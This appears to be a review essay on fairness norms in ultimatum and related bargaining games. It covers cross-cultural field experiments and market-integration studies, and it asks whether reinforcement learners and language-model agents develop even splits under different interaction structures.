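# Interaction structure and the emergence of fairness norms among learning agents

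## The ultimatum game, learning agents and what counts as a fairness norm

A fairness norm is a shared pattern of dividing gains that group members maintain by accepting or rewarding those who follow it and refusing, avoiding or fining those who break it. Economists have studied such norms since the early 1980s with short bargaining games for real money. Anthropologists took the same games to farmers, herders and foragers, and other researchers now run them with software that learns, from simple simulated learners to large language models. Every such study has to set an *interaction structure*, which determines who meets whom, how often, what they know about the past, and how free they are to leave or choose a partner. Researchers do not yet know how far fair division, and the punishment of unfair division, depend on that structure. The question has practical importance for anyone who lets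 software bargain for them.

Suppose two hospitals each use a software agent to order supplies. If the agents pool an order for gloves, the supplier takes $100 off the bill, and the agents have to agree on how to share the saving. One of them proposes to keep $90. If the other refuses, the hospitals order separately and save nothing, so refusing costs the second hospital $10. If the agents pool orders every working day, a refusal today may bring a better proposal tomorrow. If they will never meet again, refusing brings no later benefit, so an agent built only to save money should take the $10. People in that position very often refuse it. Whether a learning agent refuses depends on what it learned and from whom.

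### Three games

The hospitals' problem is an *ultimatum game*. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and the responder either accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. If the sum is $100 and the responder accepts an offer of $30, the proposer keeps $70. If both players care only about money and meet once, the responder will accept any positive offer, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest positive amount the rules allow, which is $10 if offers come in steps of ten.

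People do not play that way. In the first experiment, which Werner Güth and two colleagues published in 1982, proposers offered an average of 36.7 percent of sums between 4 and 10 German marks, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40 percent, with responders rejecting 16 percent of offers. *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the experimental record and reports that most offers fall between 40 and 50 percent and that responders often reject offers below 20 percent. Average offers vary widely between groups. One group of 21 people in Peru offered 26 percent, and one group of 11 in Japan offered 51 percent. The offered share falls as the sum grows, but by less than six percentage points between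 the smallest and largest stakes in the pooled data, measured against national income per head.

Many experimenters ask the responder to decide on every possible offer before hearing the real one. They use the answers to find the player's *minimum acceptable offer*, the lowest offer, up to an even split, that the player no longer rejects. Somebody who refuses $0 and $10 but accepts $20 or more has a minimum acceptable offer of $20. The measure stops at an even split because some people also refuse offers above half. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) used this procedure in 15 populations on five continents, and 56.5 percent of responders rejected an offer of 10 percent. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offer more and responders accept less readily under this procedure than when responders react only to the actual offer.

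Proposers may offer $40 out of $100 because they think it fair, or because they expect the responder to refuse $10. The *dictator game* helps separate these motives because one player divides the sum and the other cannot refuse. A divider who wants only money gives nothing. Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games in 1994 and found significantly larger offers in the ultimatum game, so fear of rejection accounts for part of what proposers give. That finding rests mostly on Western subjects. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of 96 ultimatum and 144 dictator results, reports that the gap between the games is harder to detect in less developed countries.

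The *third-party punishment game* adds an observer to the dictator game. In the version Henrich and colleagues used, one player divides $100 with a recipient, say by keeping $90 and giving $10, and the observer holds $50. The observer may pay $10 to take $30 away from the divider, which would leave the divider with $60, the observer with $40 and the recipient still with $10. An observer who wanted only money would never pay. Yet in Fehr and Fischbacher's *Third-party punishment and social norms*, almost two-thirds of observers punished unfair divisions, and they punished worse divisions more heavily. Henrich and colleagues likewise found that two-thirds of observers were willing to pay when the divider gave nothing.

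Both the responder's refusal and the observer's fine are *costly punishment*, in which a player gives up some of their own payoff to reduce another's. The fine is better evidence of a norm because the observer has no money at stake in the division. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) looked at how people who reject low offers behave as dictators. Some shared fairly, but others were competitive people who seem to punish out of spite, and a count of rejections does not distinguish the two groups. *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment* takes punishment by outside observers as strong evidence that people expect a dictator to share.

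### Who meets whom, and how often

All the results above come from people who met a stranger once, or at most a series of strangers. Writers on fairness often use "repeated" for several different arrangements, and the two purchasing agents could be in any of these four.

| Structure | What the purchasing agents do | Who can respond later to a stingy offer |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot exchange | Pool one order and never meet again; nobody else learns what happened | Nobody |
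| Random rematching | Pool an order every day, each time with a new, randomly drawn agent that knows nothing of earlier days | Nobody who knows about it |
| Repeated exchange | Pool orders with the same partner day after day | That partner |
| Repetition with reputation | Pool orders with partners who can see how each agent treated others before | Any later partner |

Random rematching causes most of the confusion because it looks like repetition. The agent plays many rounds and can learn from them, but it never meets the same partner again, so refusing an offer cannot earn it a better one from the same proposer. It does gain experience, which can affect play. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that inexperienced players offer more than those who have already played against other strangers, which is one reason they used first-round results wherever a paper reported them. The meta-analysis of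 ultimatum and dictator games left out every experiment in which people kept the same partner, in order "to avoid reputation effects". Here "reputation" means what a partner remembers. It is clearer to keep the word for what other people can see, because a bad record of that kind affects an agent's dealings with the whole market, not just with one partner.

A simulated agent that learns by trial and error needs thousands of rounds before it behaves sensibly, so it cannot learn from a single meeting. A "one-shot" result for such an agent therefore describes one of two different experiments, either training under random rematching or a test that follows training under some other structure.

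The value of a future meeting depends on two numbers that are also often confused. The *continuation probability*, p, is a property of the interaction structure: the chance that the same pair plays another round. The *discount factor*, γ, is a property of the learning agent: the weight it gives to future reward. A payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by (pγ)ᵗ. Suppose a responder gets $20 a day, and one refusal would permanently raise the proposer's offer to $50. Accepting $20 every day is worth 20/(1 − pγ). Refusing once is worth nothing today and 50pγ/(1 − pγ) afterwards. Refusing is therefore worth more when pγ is above 0.4. An agent with unlimited patience and a 30 percent chance of seeing its partner again should accept the $20, and so should an agent that keeps its partner forever but values tomorrow at 30 percent of today. The market's organiser can make the first pair meet more often,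 but only the second agent's designer can make it more patient.

Theorists can swap the discount factor for the continuation probability because only their product enters the sum, but experimenters have reason to be more careful. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, call the two "very different environments" in practice, and their results support this. Their subjects played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. The weight on the next round was always 0.75. In one version, this was purely a continuation probability, so a pair could expect four rounds. In another, the pair played four certain rounds with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each time, and the game could end at random only after that, for seven expected rounds in all. Cooperation was highest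 with the plain random ending. In the longer version, more people defected in every round, although one might have expected longer relationships to help. The same caution also applies to the ultimatum game, because evidence that patient agents are fair is not yet evidence that long relationships make agents fair.

### What a learning agent starts with

*Reinforcement learning* means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *Q-learning*, one form of it, the agent keeps a table with a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate; now and then it tries one at random. After each round it corrects the entry it has just used. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the standard rule, here in slightly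 simpler notation:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward received, and s′ is the situation that follows. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value the agent currently expects from s′. The learning rate α sets how much one round changes the old estimate, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a proposer's entry for "offer half" stands at 300. It offers half, keeps $50, and moves to a situation whose best entry is 400. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the new estimate is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × (50 + 360), or 311. With γ at zero, the same round gives 275, and further rounds would pull the entry down towards 50, the immediate payoff. Refusing an offer pays zero immediately, so an agent that puts no weight on the future can never value it above accepting a small sum. An agent with γ at 0.9 can value a refusal more highly if it leads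 to a situation where proposers have begun to offer more.

The 2024 simulations by Zheng and colleagues pair two such learners, who swap roles each round and base their choices on what both did in the previous round. The proposer can make a low offer, an even split or an overgenerous offer, and the responder picks a minimum acceptable offer from the same three amounts. Even splits prevail when the learning rate is low and the discount factor is high. The same two agents stay together throughout, including the hundred million rounds before measurement begins. The simulations vary the agents' patience while keeping the interaction structure fixed.

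A *language-model agent* is a large language model that acts in a game, market or task on its own or someone's behalf. It has learned to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, which includes people haggling, complaining about bad deals and explaining the ultimatum game. Developers then adjust the model in *post-training*, using examples, human ratings or rewards. During a game its parameters normally stay fixed, and it adapts only to its instructions and the record of earlier rounds. Its first offer therefore already reflects its training, whereas a Q-learner's first offer is random.

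The payoffs may also be vague. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a procurement agent that is told to "get a good deal" but also tries to help the supplier's agent, with no score attached to either aim. Without those scores, we can't use a payoff table to predict what a market of such agents will come to regard as a proper division.

### When an even split is a norm

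Anagnou and Salge define a norm as a regularity that the members of a community maintain socially, and that is one of several on which similar communities could have settled. Uniform behaviour is therefore not enough. In a standard example, animals in a dry landscape drink at the same water hole because there is only one. Similarly, a thousand purchasing agents could all split the saving equally without the equal split being a norm. Social maintenance requires that the agents can affect one another, that each has a stake (something it acts as if it cares about), and that each can affect the others' stakes through reward or punishment. The definition does not specify what goes on inside the agents, so it applies to villagers, Q-learners and language models.

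Each part of the definition comes with a test.

- **Regularity.** Does the variation in behaviour across the population shrink? If offers stay scattered between 5 and 60 percent, there is nothing to explain.
- **Maintenance.** Take away the agents' means of affecting each other's stakes. Does the pattern disappear? If it survives and the community never maintained it by reward or punishment, it was not a norm of that community.
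- **Different outcomes.** Run the system many times from similar conditions. Does it settle on different patterns in different runs? If it always ends in the same place, the structure of the interaction has fixed the result.

The maintenance test separates a fairness norm from a best response that each agent learns alone. If every purchasing agent deals only with one supplier's fixed program, which rejects any offer below 40 percent, each will soon learn by itself to offer 40. The agents don't react to one another's offers, and each would go on offering 40 if the others vanished, even though their behaviour would look like a convention to an observer. Anagnou and Salge call such a case environmental scaffolding. Following a real norm may also be a best response, but then each agent is responding to the behaviour of other members of the group, who respond in turn.

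The dictator game already provides a laboratory test of how much offers in the ultimatum game depend on enforcement, because it removes the responder's power to reject. Forsythe and colleagues found that offers drop without that power, and the drop is roughly the part of human generosity that depended on the threat of rejection. The money people still give is harder to classify. Anagnou and Salge allow that a pattern may outlive its enforcement when people have internalised it, and they count it as normative if the same community once enforced it. A designer can also produce sharing that never needed enforcement. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives Q-learners fairness as an objective alongside their own payoff. Equal splits among such agents may be useful to study, but they are weak evidence that agents can build a norm between them, because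 the designer put part of the fairness into the reward.

Farming most clearly illustrates the requirement of different outcomes. Where harvests can fail, landowners and labourers often share the crop to spread the risk. The environment largely explains why they share, but it does not determine the size of each share. In survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, which Anagnou and Salge take from the economist Peyton Young, nearly everybody within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. In high-speed trading, by contrast, firms constantly react to one another and each firm's speed hurts the others' profits, but every such market ends in the same race towards the fastest technology available. Without a way to punish speed, the firms cannot settle on anything slower.

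Under this requirement, if every population of learners ended at an even split, that split would not count as a norm, however harshly the agents punished anyone who departed from it. That seems too strict as a matter of ordinary language, but the requirement is still a useful diagnostic. Runs that always agree suggest that the structure, perhaps together with the agents' built-in leanings, determined the outcome, while runs that diverge show that history affected it. In the simulations of Zheng and colleagues, some pairs end at the even split and others at the low offer under identical settings. When the low offer is 25 percent of the sum, about four choices in five are fair. Two agents make a very small community, but they meet the requirement better than a population that always reaches the same split.

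The definition also allows unfair norms. For artificial agents, Anagnou and Salge give the example of a simulated market in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. A group of purchasing agents could likewise come to enforce a 70–30 split. To show that agents have acquired a *fairness* norm, a study has to show both that they divide gains evenly, or nearly so, and that their reactions to one another sustain that division.

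Three views of where fairness comes from lead to different predictions. The first is that life in markets teaches people to deal fairly with strangers. This fits the higher offers found in more market-oriented societies, but it would count against this view if offers to anonymous strangers did not rise with market exposure among otherwise similar groups. The second is that fairness comes from repeated dealings with the same partner, who may refuse future offers if treated greedily now. It would count against this view if learners came to split evenly under random rematching, with no record of the past and no earlier training with a fixed partner. The third is that language-model agents inherit fairness from human text and post-training. It would count against this view if agents' offers depended only on the payoffs and structure of the game, regardless of which model they ran on or how its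 developers trained it.

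## The view that markets teach fairness towards strangers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a large group of collaborators have made the fullest case that people learn from trade to be fair to strangers. They first observe that most human relationships do not call for such fairness. In a village of two hundred, people deal with relatives, partners who return favours, and elders or chiefs, and custom sets what each owes the others. A market brings together people who do not know one another and may never meet again, and those customs do not cover how they should treat each other.

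Henrich sets out the argument most plainly in an article for Evonomics (2016). Traders who expect strangers to cheat them stay at home, so a market works only if people show strangers some trust and fairness. A trader's reputation therefore comes to depend on following rules that apply to everyone. These rules sometimes conflict with older loyalties, because they forbid a trader to help a cousin by cheating a stranger. People learn the rules from those around them, especially the successful and respected, and eventually follow them even when nobody is watching. The learning is slow, and fair offers and refusals of unfair ones reach adult levels only in the mid-twenties. On this account, proposers make low offers in the ultimatum game because they know no rule about sharing cash with a stranger and keep it for family and neighbours, not because they are greedy.

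The researchers used anonymous games that people play only once because, as Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004) reason in *Overview and Synthesis*, these separate what people do to protect a reputation or earn a return favour from what they value for its own sake. People who have internalised a rule about how to treat strangers should follow it even when they have nothing to gain later. If markets teach that rule, populations that depend more on markets should make higher offers to anonymous partners.

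### Fifteen small-scale societies

The first project grew out of a result from 1996, when Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who grow crops in forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. University students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta had all played the game in much the same way, but the Machiguenga offered only 26 percent. *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that twelve field researchers then took the game to fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. In all, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages.

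People did not play as pure self-interest predicts in any of the societies, but the averages varied far more than they do between industrialised countries. The table lists eight of the societies, with the researchers' rankings of how much each depends on cooperation outside the family and how much it takes part in markets. Higher numbers mean more of each.

| Society | Livelihood | Cooperation rank | Market rank | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
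|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua, Ecuador | Forest gardens | 1 | 2 | 25% | 0 of 14 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Forest gardens | 1 | 4.5 | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 4 | 1.25 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Forest gardens | 1 | 2.75 | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardens | 3 | 4.75 | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 2 | 9.25 | 44% | 2 of 56 |
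| Aché, Paraguay | Gardens and foraging | 6 | 5 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whaling and trade | 7 | 9 | 57% | 4 of 20, all invented low offers |

Henrich and colleagues attribute many of these differences to habits that people brought into the game from daily life. Machiguenga families provide for themselves and expect little from anyone outside the household, so proposers offered little and responders accepted it. In Lamalera, nobody can catch a whale alone, and crews divide the carcass by detailed rules. Hadza hunters share meat but often grudgingly, which fits the group's low offers and frequent refusals. Among the Au and their neighbours the Gnau, accepting a gift creates a debt to the giver, and responders refused offers above half nearly as often as offers below half.

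The Orma gave the clearest example of play matching a local custom. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. The Orma recognised this as a *harambee*, a Kenyan custom of collecting money for a school or a road. Richer families pay more towards a harambee, and richer Orma gave more in the game. This was the only one of the twelve data sets tested for an effect of wealth in which wealth predicted behaviour.

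Researchers offered these interpretations after seeing the results, and a resourceful ethnographer could probably find a custom to fit almost any offer. The researcher working with the Aché explained the ultimatum game to them by comparing it with how they share the fat of a hunted animal, so their nearly equal offers may partly reflect that comparison.

Fear of refusal explains offers less well than one might expect. Henrich and colleagues used the rejections in each society to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer the most. Average offers were higher than this in every society where they could make the estimate, though in about half the difference was too small to be sure of. Ordinary dislike of risk cannot explain these higher offers. It would account for those of Shona farmers in Zimbabwe only if a proposer valued an even chance of keeping $9 out of $10 at no more than four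 cents. Pessimism about refusals might explain the higher offers, however. In several societies, proposers behaved as if they had a good idea of the highest offer anyone might refuse, and offered slightly more. Their offers therefore do not prove that they wanted to be fair.

To explain the differences between societies, the researchers ranked each one on *payoffs to cooperation*, meaning how far its economy depends on working with people outside the immediate family, and on *aggregate market integration*, which averages its ranks for market exchange, settlement size and political complexity. Their fitted equation, in percentage points of the sum, is:

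mean offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × (payoffs to cooperation) + 1.2 × (aggregate market integration)

The predicted average offer is 34 percent for the Machiguenga, who actually offered 26 percent, and 52 percent for Lamalera, where the actual average was 57 percent. Together, the two rankings account for 47 percent of the variation in average offers between societies. Payoffs to cooperation have a slightly larger effect than markets.

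That is a strong result for fifteen societies, but the measures behind it were rough. The field researchers made most of the rankings by standing in a line and changing places until everyone agreed, and they already knew how their own groups had played. *Overview and Synthesis* gives both the Quichua and the Achuar, another people in Ecuador whom the same researcher studied, a 1 for payoffs to cooperation. The 2005 article leaves the Quichua at 1 but gives the Achuar a 5, which raises the equation's prediction for them from 31 to 40 percent, closer to the 43 percent they offered. The new figure may correct an error, but with so few societies, one error can affect the result.

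The market ranking also had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking for anonymous dealings and correlated closely with political complexity and settlement size, so the data cannot separate the effect of trading from that of living in a large, complicated society full of strangers. Henrich and colleagues wrote that they had "no way of knowing the direction of causality".

### The 2010 study

A second round of fieldwork, which also produced the 2006 results on punishment, met several of these objections. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports on 2,148 people in 15 populations, from foragers to wage workers in rural Missouri, who played the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games for a day's wage. The researchers now measured *market integration* as the share of a household's calories that it buys, instead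 of using a ranking. They measured community size separately and recorded whether people followed a world religion (Christianity or Islam).

Offers rose with market integration in all three games. On average, people whose households bought 20 percentage points more of their food offered 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the sum. Across the 15 populations, average market integration accounted for 52 percent of the variation in average dictator offers. Fear of refusal cannot explain these offers, because recipients in the dictator game cannot refuse. Henrich writes in Evonomics that the pattern held after controlling for income, wealth, education, household size, sex, age, religion and community size.

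Henrich and colleagues also compared two imaginary people. One lives entirely outside the market and follows a local religion, while the other buys all their food and follows a world religion. Their model predicts that the second will offer 23 percentage points more in the dictator game, 20 more in the ultimatum game and 11 more in the third-party game. Going from buying no food to buying all of it is five steps of 20 points, which together correspond to an increase in offers of between 10 and 17 points, so at least six of the 23 points in the dictator game come from religion.

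Punishment increased with community size, as the researchers had predicted, but market integration did not predict it. People in larger communities had higher minimum acceptable offers, both as responders and as third-party observers. The researchers' explanation is that a small community can rely on reputation. If everyone soon hears that somebody divided a catch unfairly, neighbours can avoid that person or withhold help while losing little themselves. In a large community, the news reaches too few of the people the offender will meet next, so fairness lasts only if people are willing to accept a loss to punish offenders on the spot.

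If that is right, people can make fair offers even where responders rarely punish unfair ones, as happened on Yasawa Island in Fiji. Henrich and Henrich (2014), in *Fairness Without Punishment*, ran three games in two villages with about 210 inhabitants in total, and then with students at Emory University in Atlanta. Average offers in the ultimatum game were 39 percent in Fiji and 41 percent in Atlanta, and the villagers' most common offer in all three games was half. Yet more than 70 percent of village responders would have accepted an offer of zero, which every student refused. To earn the most on average, a villager should have offered 10 percent, for an expected return of 77 percent of the sum, while a student should have offered 30 percent.

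The villagers divided money almost as evenly as the students, although their partners did little to enforce even splits. Under the previous section's definition, these splits count as a fairness norm only if the community maintains them, or once did, in some other way. A village that size might do so through gossip and everyday favours, which an anonymous game is designed to exclude. The threat of refusal seems to have mattered more in Atlanta, where offers were nine points higher in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, compared with four points higher in Fiji.

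### How far the inference holds

With only fifteen populations, the size of the association is very uncertain. The estimated share of variance explained is 52 percent, a correlation of about 0.72, but if the populations are independent cases, the usual 95 percent interval for the true share runs from about 11 to about 81 percent. The association is probably real, since it appeared in two projects with different measures and partly different peoples.

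This evidence also concerns averages for whole societies. In the first project, a person's society accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers, and the rest was among people in the same society. The two rankings explain roughly half of the differences between societies, so they explain about 6 percent of the variation among individuals.

Within those societies, a person's market exposure usually did not predict how much they offered. People who worked for wages offered no more than others in six of the groups that Henrich and colleagues examined, including the Machiguenga, the Tsimane and the Aché. The Orma were the clear exception. Machiguenga families who gave more land to cash crops tended to offer more, but only marginally. On Yasawa, Henrich and Henrich found little sign that more market-integrated villagers offered more. These results count against the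 simplest version of the theory, in which each person learns fairness from their own buying and selling. They fit better with the version Henrich defends, because a villager who never goes to market can still learn a rule from neighbours who do. That version is harder to test because researchers must compare whole communities, which gives them far fewer cases.

Two peoples of Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Sursurunga, do not fit the trend. In the 2010 data, both offered well above what would be predicted from how little food they bought. In places where giving brings prestige and accepting creates a debt, a large offer to an unknown person may have little to do with fairness as a Missouri shopper would understand it. These two exceptions don't refute the statistical trend, but they show that people can arrive at nearly equal offers without buying and selling much, and that the same offer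 can follow from different rules.

The evidence for religion is weaker than the evidence for markets. In Evonomics, Henrich calls religion the only factor besides markets that mattered consistently, but the 2010 article reports that the association between religion and fairness did not hold across all measures of fairness. The combined predictions of 23 and 20 points include a contribution from religion, so they deserve less confidence than the figures for markets alone.

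The anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace raised a more basic challenge. They reasoned that if fairness norms belong to whole peoples, members of one people should play alike, and their offers should match what responders will accept. Their paper *The evolution of fairness* (Lamba and Mace, 2013) found neither pattern in 21 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people of central India who share a language and way of life. About 340 people took part, according to Hazlitt's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness*. Half was the most common offer overall, but The Dish's *What’s Fair Is Fair* (2014) reports that some villages offered around 30 percent and others as much as 70. That range is wider than the one between the fifteen societies of the first project. If villages of one people differ so much, the average from one or two villages may reveal little about their society.

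The second part of the test is less telling because responders refused only five offers in the whole experiment, leaving very little variation to compare with the proposers' behaviour. The first part is harder to dismiss, and the earlier project found a similar pattern among the Hadza, who offered 40 percent on average in large camps and 27 percent in small ones.

Henrich's group had already answered a similar criticism by Lamba and Mace (2011). The group's letter, *Culture does account for variation in game behavior* (2012), points out that 8 of the 15 sites in the first project and 11 of the 16 in the second included more than one community, and one site included nine. The longer version, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), argues that the Indian study extends their work instead of contradicting it. On their theory, people learn norms for particular situations, so behaviour can differ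 between villages that share the same norms. The blog post *Behavior Changes Along With Conditions* (2015) quotes the letter's central line: "as conditions vary, so too does behavior, even if people share such norms."

The reply answers the complaint about sampling but concedes much on the larger issue. If offers can change while the norm stays the same, an average offer is poor evidence of a people's norm. The market view can still hold, provided that differences between villages correspond to differences in their exposure to markets.

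According to a rival theory, none of this behaviour reflects rules about strangers. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could expect to meet almost anyone again. An instinct to share and to refuse insulting offers would have benefited people in those conditions. The instinct still operates when experimenters promise people that they will never meet their partner, much as a sad film makes people cry even though they know the actors are fine.

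Henrich and colleagues answer that this theory predicts the wrong pattern. People in the smallest and least market-integrated societies live most nearly as the theory supposes our ancestors lived, so they should misapply the instinct at least as much as anyone else, yet they made some of the lowest offers. An experiment in Sierra Leone gives some further support. In *Know your neighbor*, Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018) had 316 pairs from small villages play the ultimatum game with or without learning who their partner was. Average offers rose when proposers knew the receiver's identity, so villagers evidently distinguish acquaintances from anonymous partners.

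The reply works against the idea of a fixed instinct that everyone shares, but less well against the idea that people form habits in their own lasting relationships and then apply them to strangers. The first project partly supports this second idea, since payoffs to cooperation predicted offers at least as well as markets did. The whalers of Lamalera, who made the highest offers, depend on crews who must go to sea together again. Much of the ethnographic interpretation also describes people treating an anonymous partner by the rules of familiar relationships.

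### Later evidence on market exposure

Since 2010, researchers have looked for settings where market exposure differs but culture, law and schooling do not, or where people's own character does not determine who lives near a market.

*Market integration accounts for local variation in generalized altruism* (Baldassarri, 2020) compares communities within Italy. Baldassarri's assistants dropped 5,980 stamped, addressed letters in the streets of 188 communities, and she counted how many passers-by posted. A passer-by who posts a letter helps someone they will never meet, and nobody can reward or punish them for it. The share of letters posted varied by region, from 54 percent in Marche to 10 percent in Calabria. More letters arrived from places with faster economic growth between 1871 and 1951, clusters of small exporting firms, more people in the workforce, and more private than public employment.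 These associations held when she compared places within the north, centre or south.

The theory also implies that people used to markets should treat outsiders well, and passers-by did. They posted 29.6 percent of letters addressed to people with Italian names and 30.4 percent of those addressed to Mohamed Hassan. Only 5.8 percent of letters to members of parliament arrived. Baldassarri states that the design does not permit causal conclusions. Prosperous places differ from poor ones in more ways than her controls can capture.

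Greenland allows a closer comparison, because people in the same village differ sharply in how far they take part in the market. Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco ran experiments on rule-breaking with 543 people in 13 villages, as summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022). Market participants behaved more morally towards anonymous others and treated outsiders and co-villagers by the same standard. People who did not take part in the market behaved better towards co-villagers than towards outsiders. This closely fits Henrich's account, in which people outside the market also have rules, but the rules concern people they know. It also contrasts with the weak results for individuals in the first project. However, villagers chose whether to take part in the market, so the more even-handed among them may have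 been more likely to join.

That objection applies to nearly all of this research, but evidence from Ethiopia partly answers it. Customary rights tie Oromo herders to their land, so those who like dealing with strangers can't easily move closer to a market. Henrich reports in Evonomics that Devesh Rustagi measured the herders' willingness to cooperate with strangers and found more of it among those who lived nearer a market. Distances to the market ranged from a few hours' travel to a full day. Differences in wealth, literacy and land did not explain the pattern. *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi, 2023) treats the location of Ethiopian markets as a natural experiment. The setting suits the theory well because one party to a deal often knows more than the other and no outside authority enforces the bargain.

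In *Market exposure and human morality* (2023), Benjamin Enke used a catalogue of folk tales from 943 pre-industrial societies to count how often ideas such as trade and money appeared alongside ideas about morality. Societies whose tales referred more to markets also referred more to helping, trust, guilt and shame, and more to universal values such as fairness relative to loyalties such as family and homeland. A one standard deviation increase in the market index was associated with a 0.40 standard deviation increase in universal values. The link held even between neighbouring peoples less than 100 kilometres apart.

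To test whether markets cause the difference, Enke used only the part of market activity that geography predicts. Peoples near old trade routes had more chances to trade, and so did those who lived where different kinds of land meet, because herders and farmers have different things to sell. The associations mostly held. For universal values they grew to between 1.3 and 1.8 standard deviations, at least three times the simple estimate. This increase may mean that the folk tales measure markets poorly, which would have hidden part of the effect in the simple estimate. It may also mean that trade routes changed morals in other ways, for instance by bringing religions and conquerors. For trust, the estimate was no longer statistically significant when Enke compared only peoples within the same modern country. He calls the causal evidence tentative and acknowledges that counting words does not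 distinguish a tale that praises sharing from one that mocks it.

Max Posch and Itzchak Tzachi Raz study the United States between 1850 and 1920, using the fact that growth in railways and population opened some counties to trade sooner than others. Their working paper, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Markets, Culture, and Cooperation in 1850-1920 U.S.* (2025), reports that better market access increased tolerance, trust in people generally and cooperation beyond the family. Migrants who moved to more market-integrated places adapted quickly, especially those whose work exposed them to commerce. Among these studies, this is the most direct evidence that people change after they arrive, although railways also bring newspapers and newcomers, so trade may not be the only cause. Experiments that randomly assign people to market conditions have given more mixed results. Chen and Reinhart (2024),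 in *Markets and Morality*, found that competitive pay raised donations by productive workers in poorer countries and lowered them among less productive ones.

These studies make it more likely than it seemed in 2010 that exposure to markets causes people to treat strangers better. They give less support to the narrower claim about fair division, because they measure posted letters, honesty, trust, cooperation and the vocabulary of folk tales, and people can be honest with strangers and still drive a hard bargain. The evidence on how people divide a sum of money with strangers still comes mainly from the two cross-cultural projects.

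The 2010 measure, the share of calories that people buy, also does not record who sold them the food. On Yasawa, villagers could buy flour and sugar from neighbours who kept a small stock at home, or wait for the monthly cargo ship and trade in a distant town. Neighbours will know each other for years, but a villager who sells crabs in the town may never meet the buyer again. The measure can therefore show that fairness towards strangers goes with market life, but not that people learned it from dealing with strangers, since some may have learned it from a shopkeeper they saw every week.

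## The view that a lasting partner makes fairness pay

A customer who buys flour from the same shopkeeper every week can refuse a bad price today and hope for a better one next week, but a traveller passing through town will be gone by then. On the second view, this difference explains fair dealing, because agents that care only about their own earnings will learn to share with a lasting partner and take what they can from strangers. The view does not depend on a rule about strangers, a taste for fairness or a culture that passes either of them on, so researchers can test it on simulated learners that have none of these.

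### Payoff-seekers among strangers

Under random rematching, a purchasing agent that refuses $10 out of $100 gains nothing later from refusing, so an agent that learns from its earnings will come to accept the $10. Once most responders accept $10, a proposer who offers $10 keeps $90, while one who offers half keeps $50, so low offers spread. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes the same result in a simple model of natural selection, where responders evolve to accept every positive offer.

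This argument assumes that proposers keep making low offers while responders learn to accept them. If proposers stop before responders have learned this, a responder who would refuse $10 no longer loses anything by it and has no reason to change.

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) models two very large populations, proposers and responders, whose members meet at random to divide a pie of 40 slices. Each proposer has an offer and each responder has a minimum acceptable offer. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average for its population and declines if it earns less, at a rate proportional to the difference. Biologists use this rule, the *replicator dynamics*, to describe evolution, but it also follows from a simple model of learning. When all 40 strategies were equally common at the start, the populations settled on an offer of nine slices, or 22.5 percent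 of the pie.

Gale and colleagues then added noise by letting a small share of agents mistake the game for another one and choose at random. Confused proposers keep making low offers, which gives responders a reason to accept them, while confused responders keep refusing low offers, which gives proposers a reason to avoid them. Offers therefore depend on which side is noisier. They settled at seven slices with equal noise on both sides and at nine with more noise among responders. They fell to two or three slices when proposers were ten times as noisy as responders, and to the minimum of one slice when proposers were a hundred times as noisy.

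Responders are probably noisier than proposers, because a responder who faces a tiny offer loses little by making a mistake. When Gale and colleagues made each side's noise depend on how much it had at stake, offers settled at nine slices in all sixteen settings they report.

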